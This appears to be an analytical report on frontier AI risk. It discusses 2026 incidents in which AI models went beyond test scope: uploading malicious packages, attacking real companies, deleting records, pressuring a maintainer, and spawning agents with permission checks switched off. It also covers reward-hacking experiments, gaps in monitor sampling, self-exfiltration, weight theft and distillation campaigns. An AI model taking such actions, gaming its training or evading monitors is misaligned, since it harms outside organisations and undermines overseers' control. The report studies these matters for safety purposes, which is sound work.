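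The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In its later assessment, Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs get their components. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

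The UK institute gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to an earlier congressional letter, also from the Office of Rep. Casar, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub and used fake online profiles to pressure its maintainer.

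The UK test's nine runs in 43 is about 21%, while Anthropic's original three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. Neither rate measures how often a model would misbehave in ordinary work. Anthropic's set included any run where Claude might have reached the internet, whether or not it had a reason to, while the UK test gave a very capable model both a hacking task and an open connection.

### What the setup caused and what the models chose

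The people running Anthropic's tests made several mistakes. All four prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. A model that has been told it is in a simulation has some reason to treat a website as part of the exercise, especially if the site has the same name as the target.

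In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later withdrew much of that explanation because the explanation relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers reran the models from points in the middle of each incident, changed the evidence the models saw, and checked whether they acted differently. This is a much better way to tell a misunderstanding from a willingness to do harm, because a model that has only misunderstood should stop when corrected.

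The misunderstanding seems to have mattered a lot for Opus 4.7, which attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attacks. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

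Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm for the sake of a narrow task. The other incidents support this conclusion, because configuration errors explain them less well. The UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was meant to be sealed. Better containment might have prevented all of these intrusions, but it would not have made the models more careful.

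Somewhat reassuringly, Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that Claude had goals beyond the exercise, tried to hide its actions or worked with other agents. The OpenAI agents on the German wiki did work together, which is more worrying. But the incidents are strong evidence of recklessness and only weak evidence of scheming, because none of them resembles a model patiently weakening safety research so that a successor can seize power.

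In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic found strong reassurance against harms that would require long, reliable work without detection, and less against harm from a single action. Part of that reassurance rested on models' limited ability. That part is weaker now that models can pursue an intrusion for 10 hours or more, although the models that did so did not try to avoid detection.

A likely contributor is reward hacking, where a model learns to score well in training without doing the task properly. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that cheating in training can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused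 the real incidents. Anthropic says cheating was not the only cause.

### Dangers outside the eight pathways

Mowshowitz has two main objections to the August analysis. The first is that its formula, though true by definition, doesn't help much if nobody can measure the factors. The second is that a company that has prepared for eight dangers learns little from its success against them about how it would handle a ninth. For the same reason, researchers test a model on examples it wasn't trained on.

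The OpenAI incidents support the second objection with real cases. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic focuses on intentional harm, whereas most of the harm at OpenAI was incidental. Accidentally corrupting a training process can have the same effect as targeted sabotage.

Mowshowitz also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much safer than pervasive misalignment. A model might be misaligned only when it is confident it is not being tested, or when it has a lot to gain, and those are the conditions in which a company would most want it to behave well.

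The best reply is that no list of dangers can be complete, so a company has to start with the ones it can describe. Many precautions, such as giving a model less access, also help against dangers that nobody has listed. Breaking the argument into separate claims makes it easier to criticise. Mowshowitz broadly accepts that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely but rejects the claim that Anthropic would probably contain it. That distinction would be harder to draw if the company had published only a rating. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and their behaviour may change suddenly as they grow more capable.

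This defends the method well but the result less well. The analysis shows where people disagree and what evidence would change their minds, but the rating of "low" is still the company's judgement of its own models rather than a measurement.

### What a developer can do

A developer can begin with an alignment assessment to look for dangerous tendencies before giving the model much access. Researchers test the model's behaviour, read its written reasoning, and examine its internal activity for signs that the two don't match. Anthropic admits that its pre-release assessments did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. Its tests had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs of whether it was simulated or real.

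It has since built such a test. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test may be weak evidence of how they would treat real systems. Mowshowitz notes a related difficulty, that a model Anthropic had trained to cheat did so significantly less when researchers presented the task as a test for cheating.

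A model can do damage inside the company before its public release, so the developer also needs to review it before its own staff start using it widely. Anthropic now does this earlier review, and for Model 2 it began with a limited internal deployment in places with better controls. The review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among key staff. Much of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz welcomes the practice but suggests that the main review should come before widespread internal use, if that use is the biggest danger. That would be slower, and the company would lose the evidence it gets from using the model. A small trial followed by a full review, before most staff get access, would address both problems.

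Limiting access reduces the harm from whatever the assessment misses. After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to keep hacking tests off the internet by default, to specify which targets are permitted, and to check that each exercise has a solution. It also asked testers to instruct models not to use the internet, instead of only telling the models that they have no connection. An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to work. Limits on everyday internal use have a bigger downside, because broad access makes a model useful as a researcher or programmer.

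Outside review helps with a different problem, that the company is judging its own work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the agents used inside all four companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers working on these terms can find weak arguments, but they can't easily discover facts that the company has left out.

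The terms have since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. To investigate the four hacking incidents, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to staff, who are allowed to share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks. Such access should make it much harder for a company to overlook or play down a problem, provided that evaluators don't lose their access after publishing something unwelcome.

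If these measures are not enough, the developer can withhold a model or stop work on it. Withholding it only from the public leaves the risk of sabotage in place, so the developer would also have to restrict or end its own use of the model.

A developer can also stop part of the work. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. After the July incidents, it paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Short pauses like these are practical, and they let a company fix a fault before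 a later model learns from it. They help only once someone notices the fault, and Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

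## Theft of model weights and research secrets

Filters and account bans don't stop a thief who runs a stolen copy of the model. Possible thieves include competitors, disgruntled employees, foreign intelligence services and criminals looking for something to sell. What they would want to take depends a lot on what they already have.

### What a thief can take

The weights are the most immediately useful thing to steal, because a thief gets a trained model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes the weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and sets out how a company might protect them.

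A thief needs computers to run the stolen model. One terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of weights fills 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the model needs some extra memory to work in. A criminal group could rent that many chips, whereas training a frontier model takes many thousands. Training the model to stop refusing requests doesn't take a large staff either. But 13 chips would serve only a small team. Running thousands of copies of the model at once as AI researchers would take a large data centre, and few thieves other than governments and big companies have one.

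Training code is the software that runs on chips to train a model from data. A criminal without a data centre could do almost nothing with it. Even a rival company might have to rewrite much of it, since engineers write training code for their own machines. It is worth more to someone who also has the weights and wants to keep training them.

An algorithmic insight can fit in one sentence, such as which of a dozen methods worked. A thief needs skilled researchers and many chips to use it, but for a laboratory that has both, the insight improves every later model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes an illustrative year of progress in which the computing power used for training triples and the efficiency of the algorithms also triples, for a ninefold gain. On those numbers, stealing a year of insights would help the thief as much as tripling its supply of chips.

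A criminal gang would therefore try to steal the weights. A state with its own AI programme would want everything, and might well gain more from the research insights than from the weights.

### Clymer's case for guarding weights first

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer argues that this changes once AI can do strong AI research, because someone who steals a model with that ability may be able to produce new insights on demand. The developer also loses some control. If only insights leak, the developer can cut off the thief's supply by no longer using its model to find new ones. Once the weights are stolen, stopping no longer helps much, because the thief can recklessly continue the research alone.

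The factory comparison has two problems. First, running the model takes computing power, and a thief with 13 chips can't produce much research, however capable the model is. Second, stolen weights become outdated if the developer trains a better model six months later, unless the stolen model has improved itself in the meantime. Clymer has that kind of rapid improvement in mind, so the argument depends on how fast AI-driven research turns out to be.

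The case for worrying more about insights than weights is that insights leak through people, who talk to friends at other companies and change jobs. A company can't take back either one once it is out. But losing the weights is a single event, which the company has some chance of preventing or at least noticing, while insights can leak gradually for years.

The clearest proven theft from a large AI developer fits this pattern. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, but no model weights, while secretly working with Chinese companies. According to prosecutors, Ding pasted material into a note-taking program on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account,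 which did not require an unknown software flaw. In an earlier case, which The New York Times reported in 2024, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed their technology.

Weights have also leaked through people with permission to use them. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online shortly after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model. These cases show that a developer's security includes the security of everyone it trusts with a copy. They are weak evidence of how hard a frontier model would be to steal, because neither developer was guarding these files as a company would guard its best model.

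So far, the insights are probably worth at least as much as the weights to a well-equipped rival. Anthropic's August report found that AI could not yet fully replace the company's researchers, according to Mowshowitz, so a stolen model could help a thief's researchers but not fully replace them. Clymer's argument becomes stronger as AI gets closer to replacing researchers. Clymer's more practical point, that weights are easier to protect, holds whichever is more valuable, because money is likely to achieve more when spent on guarding a huge file on a limited number of machines than on trying to stop researchers from talking.

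### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report gives companies and governments a common way to describe how secure a model's weights are. It covers 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. For each method, the researchers estimated how feasible it would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class of attacker that the defences would probably stop.

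| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Rough size of one such attack | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary good practice, such as software updates and two-step login |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Thorough use of standard industry security across the company |
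| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, a programme against insider threats, regular test attacks by outsiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Much stricter isolation, hardware that protects weights in use, close checks on suppliers and buildings |
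| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated networks, purpose-built hardware, physical limits on outgoing data, help from national security agencies |

Attacks change most in kind between SL3 and SL4. A criminal group mostly has to break in through a computer. A state can also bribe or threaten an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery, intercept communications and send people into the building. Strengthening the defenses that worked against criminals won't stop these other attacks.

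A company also can't prove its security level by passing a test. If a hundred criminal groups have failed to steal a model, that is only weak evidence that a foreign intelligence agency would fail if it made the theft a priority.

People disagree about which security level a company needs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) emphasise keeping weights from rogue actors, meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They expect the great powers to deter one another partly by spying on each other's AI projects and threatening to sabotage them. If they are right, SL3 or SL4 would protect against much of the theft that matters, and hiding a project completely from rivals might even make them more nervous. This does little to reassure a developer worried about human takeover, since a powerful government is one of the more likely actors to attempt it.

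### Access, hardware and suppliers

The cheapest improvement is to let fewer people and machines reach the weights. In plans published in 2024, Anthropic proposed replacing standing access with temporary access, which would require a stated reason and another employee's approval. Most researchers would use tools that let them work with a model without direct access to the weights. The company also planned to plant fake weights that would expose anyone who opened them.

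By February 2026, Anthropic had listed ten main controls. An attacker could beat any one of them but would have to beat several in a row to steal the weights, as an imaginary break-in shows. The attacker sends an employee to a fake login page, but the employee's physical security key works only with the real site. The attacker then tries to install malicious software on the employee's laptop, but it runs only programs that the company has approved. If the attacker gets a valid login anyway, the company's systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, and privileged logins expire after an hour. A request for the weights needs a second employee's approval, and a large transfer would be slow and might set off an alarm.

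These security measures slow research down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang classify patching known flaws as a well-defined technical problem, but insider threats, ideologically motivated leaks, and the balance between security and productivity as "wicked" problems, which have no clean solution. A company that makes its researchers wait for approval several times a day will be under pressure to make exceptions, and a patient attacker looks for those exceptions.

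Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Someone who controls the machine then may be able to copy them. A trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor, is meant to prevent this. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside this area, after checking that the machine is running approved software. Even the owner of the data centre should then be unable to read them. This matters for a company like Anthropic, which offers its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

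Clymer also suggests chips that run only software with an approved digital signature, and one-way memory stores, which would presumably let the weights in but not back out. These take years to prepare, because a developer has to persuade chip makers to build them, and experts then have to try hard to break into them before anyone relies on them. Clymer is right to insist on this testing, because researchers have repeatedly broken into the protected areas of ordinary processors.

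These measures don't help if someone has tampered with the chip before it reaches the data centre, so Clymer also wants governments and hardware companies to secure the supply chain. Software has the same problem, because a typical program contains many components that strangers wrote. Claude Mythos 5's upload to PyPI reached real systems this way. Anthropic's plans included scanning incoming packages, requiring a record of where each came from, and buying employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers.

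### Ten gigabytes a day

Weights are enormous and most secrets are small, so a company can use the size of the file against the thief. Clymer calls hardware-enforced limits on uploads a speculative but promising idea. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the hardware lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the building:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per day = 100 days

The thief would have to use the entire allowance for more than three months without being noticed, and the company might have replaced the model by then. Anthropic says that its weights are several terabytes, and three terabytes would take 300 days to steal. Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, but with the more modest aim of making a large theft slower and easier to detect.

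A thief could shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and rounding these to 4 bits usually leaves a model that still works reasonably well. One terabyte would then become 250 gigabytes, and a 100-day transfer would take 25 days. A thief who doesn't need the best possible version might compress the weights further.

Heavy legitimate traffic is a bigger difficulty. Suppose a company sends its customers 100 billion tokens a day. A token is about four characters of English text, so this is roughly 400 gigabytes, and a daily limit of 10 gigabytes would shut the business down. If the company raised the limit to 400 gigabytes, a thief who took over the whole connection could remove one terabyte in two and a half days, although customers would notice that their answers had stopped. A thief who could replace only 1% of the traffic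 without being noticed would need 250 days. The total limit therefore matters less than how much of the permitted traffic a thief could fake.

In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic described a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its live systems came from a particular set of weights. This might help prevent theft of the weights. If every outgoing answer has to be one the model would have produced, a thief can't simply replace the answers with pieces of the weights. A thief may still be able to hide a little data in the choice between two plausible answers, but that would be much slower. Anthropic has also begun digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which has already revealed one harmless fault.

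A limit on outgoing data also fails if the attacker can switch it off, so Clymer wants hardware to enforce it. It also fails if a second site holds the same weights without a limit, or if someone carries the weights out on a storage drive. The limit does almost nothing to prevent the theft of research insights. At ten gigabytes a day, or about 116 kilobytes a second, an attacker could copy out a five-megabyte document describing the company's best training methods in under a minute.

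### When the thief is the model

Self-exfiltration runs into many of the same obstacles, including the upload limit. Requiring two employees to approve access can stop a model that has obtained one employee's login details. The model would also need somewhere to run, and it would be hard to acquire a dozen or more advanced chips without raising suspicion.

A list of approved software offers little protection against a model already inside the company's systems if the model's own coding tool is on the list. The company therefore depends more on noticing unusual behaviour, and Anthropic's monitoring in August was patchy. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor checked 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. The hacking incidents that contributed to Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in this second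 group.

An upload limit makes sampling more useful because it can force a theft to take more actions. If the monitor checks each action independently with a probability of 0.2%, it has an 18% chance of checking at least one action in a theft that takes 100, and an 86% chance if the limit stretches the theft to 1,000. The monitor still has to recognise the theft when it checks, and the calculation does not hold if the model can predict which actions will go unchecked. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It left the details out of the public report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data.

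In one incident at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Staff found out because of the damage. Theft of the weights might have gone unnoticed, because copying them would have left the originals in place. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses such machines.

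Anthropic argues that people would catch a self-exfiltration attempt and could probably limit the harm if one succeeded. Mowshowitz doubts both claims and sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would be anything but quite bad. The doubt about limiting the harm is especially reasonable, since the model would be running on somebody else's servers. The hacking incidents showed that a supposedly closed connection can be open, although they were not escape attempts. An argument that depends on containment should allow for such failures.

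### What the companies have committed to

Since May 2025 Anthropic has applied protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to models that might help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined the security half of ASL-3 as strong protection against most attempts to steal weights, including those by criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and states using broad, untargeted methods. The security standard did not cover states that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected to need about 5–10% of its employees for security and related work.

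Version 2.2 also changed which employees the standard covered. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. Because the definition is based on access rather than skill, it includes a careless or resentful researcher as well as a trained spy. It might also include some staff at the cloud companies, depending on how one reads "insider".

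It is hard to agree with Anthropic that this revision was minor, because people with access to the weights are best placed to steal them, and the change took effect in the same month that the company first applied the standard to a model. Anthropic still has controls against such people, including the two-person rule, but it no longer claims that those controls are good enough. RAND's scale includes insider threats at SL3, so Anthropic's standard appears to fall somewhat short of that level.

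The reason for leaving out the most capable states has also weakened. Anthropic argued in version 2.2 that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase these states' ability to do harm. That was plausible if the harm was a weapon the state could already build, but it is less plausible if a stolen model would speed up the state's own AI research.

In version 2.2, Anthropic had made a stricter promise to have, at a minimum, security that protected the weights from state-level attackers if a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress. It had also promised to delete the weights if it couldn't meet a required security standard or find an adequate temporary substitute. Version 3 replaced these promises with a recommendation that all developers have security roughly in line with SL4 once models can automate AI research or replace scarce weapons experts. Anthropic does not commit to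 reaching that level alone, but it plans ambitious security research.

Anthropic (2026) explained this partly by citing RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. This is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker reason to drop a promise about state-level attackers in general, since SL4 also covers ordinary state operations and RAND did not describe it as impossible. Anthropic also argued that a company which stops work until its security is perfect may let companies with worse security take the lead. That could be true, but a company can make the same argument at any level of security, including a poor one.

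In August 2026 Anthropic still protected its model weights at ASL-3. According to ai.rud.is, the company admits that it could not stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of unknown software flaws, and says that no other frontier developer could either. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' defences, so its claim about them is partly a guess, though a believable one. It also expects the problem to get harder, because it is adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, attackers are gaining better AI faster than defenders are improving, and theft becomes more attractive as companies close off easier ways to obtain a model's abilities, such as distillation.

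In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much an air gap (complete separation from outside networks) would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into physical security for these environments. It also added new goals for data centres because it is now building its own.

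Anthropic's model weights could become much more valuable several months before its planned security improvements are in place. In its roadmap, the company sets a deadline of July 1, 2027 for a broad set of improvements and aims to complete only a strong majority of them. In the same roadmap, it considers it plausible that its models could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

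Google DeepMind also uses RAND's scale. In its September 2025 framework, it recommended about SL2 for models that reach its thresholds for biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. It presented these as levels for the field to adopt, so its position on automated research is close to Anthropic's.

OpenAI ties its security requirements to its own capability ratings. Under its April 2025 framework, a model rated High needs strong security controls, and OpenAI is to halt development of a model rated Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls to match. On paper, this commitment is firmer than either of the others. It could now apply to GPT-6 Astra, which may be rated Critical for hacking. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also tightened its everyday security by mid-2025,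 keeping some technology on offline computers and blocking internet connections unless someone had approved them.

### The least protected company

A thief who wants a frontier model can steal it from the company with the weakest security. Suppose three companies have equally good models that would cost $1 million, $10 million and $100 million to steal. If the best-protected company spends heavily to raise its figure to $1 billion, the thief still pays $1 million. If it instead helps the weakest company reach $10 million, the thief has to pay ten times as much. Clymer concludes that security measures are most valuable when other frontier companies can adopt them.

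This assumes that the models are about equally good. If one company is well ahead, its model is the one worth stealing, so its defences matter a great deal. That is likely in the scenario that worries Clymer most, where a few months' lead in automated research makes an enormous difference. Before then, while several companies are close together, the one with the weakest defences probably determines how hard it is to steal a frontier model. A developer preparing for both situations should favour measures that protect its own weights and that others can copy.

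Chip features fit this description well. Most developers buy from a small number of chip makers, so a protection that one developer pays to design and test could end up in everyone's data centres, whereas a security team of several hundred people is much harder to share. Clymer also recommends research on how to retrofit extreme security quickly, because companies and governments may not be willing to pay for such security until less than two years before AI becomes extremely dangerous. Clymer adds that government agencies should be involved early, since they have long experience of breaking into companies and know methods that outside testers don't. Clymer cautions that these views come from someone who reads about security as a hobby, but they are in line with RAND's view that SL5 would need government help.

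A description of defences detailed enough for a competitor to use may also help an attacker. In its August report, Anthropic named ten security controls but redacted its caveats on six of them, without revealing which six. It could perhaps share such details privately with other developers, though they might be reluctant to discuss their weaknesses with a rival. Anthropic also suggests that companies bound by credible industry-wide safety rules would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. They would still have to guard against everyone outside the agreement, and a thief from outside would again start with the member that had the weakest security.

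## How capabilities spread without a break-in

A company that can't steal a rival's model can often pay to query it and train its own model on the answers. It can also download a model whose developer has published the weights, use a rival's model as a research assistant, or hire people who know how the rival trains its models. A developer with excellent security can therefore still lose much of its lead, and its work can strengthen models that have none of its precautions.

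### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

The student's developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts and saves the answers. The student then goes through each answer one token at a time. At every position it gives a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts its weights so that the token the teacher wrote becomes more likely. Training tries to reduce this sum, in which p is the student's probability:

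loss = −log p(token 1 | prompt) − log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) − …

If the student gives the teacher's next token a 10% chance, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. Raising the chance to 60% cuts this to 0.5. After enough examples, the student tends to answer as the teacher would, even on new prompts.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that this differs from the method Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, in which the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives "car" a 70% chance and "truck" 25%, the student learns that "truck" was also plausible. A customer who sees only the word "car" doesn't get this information and generally needs more examples to compensate.

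Toner stresses that distillation can't copy a whole model. The student's developer still needs a base model, chips and engineers, though it may be able to shorten or skip some stages of training. The teacher's safeguards don't transfer either, because the classifiers stay on the teacher's servers and whoever prepares the training data can remove the refusals.

In its September report on misuse, Anthropic says that distilling a model's general reasoning can help the student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the answers it trains on contain little about either subject. If so, a filter that blocks only dangerous questions won't stop these abilities from spreading. The report doesn't give the size of this effect, which matters a lot because a slight improvement in a weak model isn't very dangerous.

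### From 16 million exchanges to 190 million

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

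OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek eleven days earlier in a memo to a US House committee, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba, in a June letter, of the largest such attack it had seen. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers.

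| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
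| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total; ran a reselling service through a shell company |
| SenseTime | None | No total; bought other people's conversations with Claude |

The September figures total about 190 million, more than eleven times February's. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the figures mix different activities. Moonshot and DeepSeek, for instance, forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. Those customers included an IT operator handling Russian defence data, who presumably didn't know it was going to an American company.

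Anthropic made these counts itself, but other evidence supports the accusations. The company used request metadata to identify particular DeepSeek researchers and to match requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory on the campaigns that names six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list.

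When Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Commentary from Fudan University similarly describes the American response as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about China's open models. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

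### How much of the gap distillation closes

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and warns against assuming that their progress comes only from theft.

The agencies base their conclusion largely on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This evidence shows that the companies found distillation worthwhile, but it doesn't show what they could have done without it. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither was public before August 2025, months after R1 came out. Part of the list must therefore refer to later versions or be mistaken.

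Benchmark scores don't establish whether distillation has narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, tracks the gap between the best models from each country on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or near the start of the campaigns that the agencies describe, and the gap widened during them. A later comparison has Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158. The agencies report that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which suggests that distillation helped, but SCSP rightly warns that a smaller gap isn't evidence of what caused the change.

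People who train models disagree less than the politicians do. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post from a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data mainly as a starting point, with the big improvements coming afterwards from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The campaigns blur this distinction somewhat, because DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, and Zhipu had it write training tasks. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argues that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong base model and a nearly frontier one. It also credits Chinese developers with strong researchers, base models and engineering.

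Without distillation, these developers could pay experts to write more of the data. According to the Zyphra post, this would probably be slower and much more expensive, but feasible in China. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent companies that lack the data of a ByteDance or a Xiaomi. Distillation probably saves a follower some months and a good deal of money, but the company would probably remain a follower with or without it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a company catch up, though catching up can make it easier to overtake the rival later.

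How capabilities spread matters to a developer that is considering slowing down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the current gap matters less than how it would change if American companies slowed down. The followers developed some of their ability themselves, and that part would keep improving. Gains from distillation depend on new American models, so they should run out unless the leading companies keep releasing better ones.

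### Account checks, hidden reasoning and regional bans

A single distillation request can look harmless. One typical prompt that Anthropic describes asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The company became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses that distillation itself is a cheap and common way to transfer skills, and notes that each of the usual extraction methods also has innocent uses.

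Blocking suspicious accounts also blocks some legitimate customers, as Toner warns. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 innocent customers. Anthropic tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation before acting, which should reduce such errors, and it can require users it suspects to verify their identity. But a reseller can open new accounts as fast as the company closes old ones, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once.

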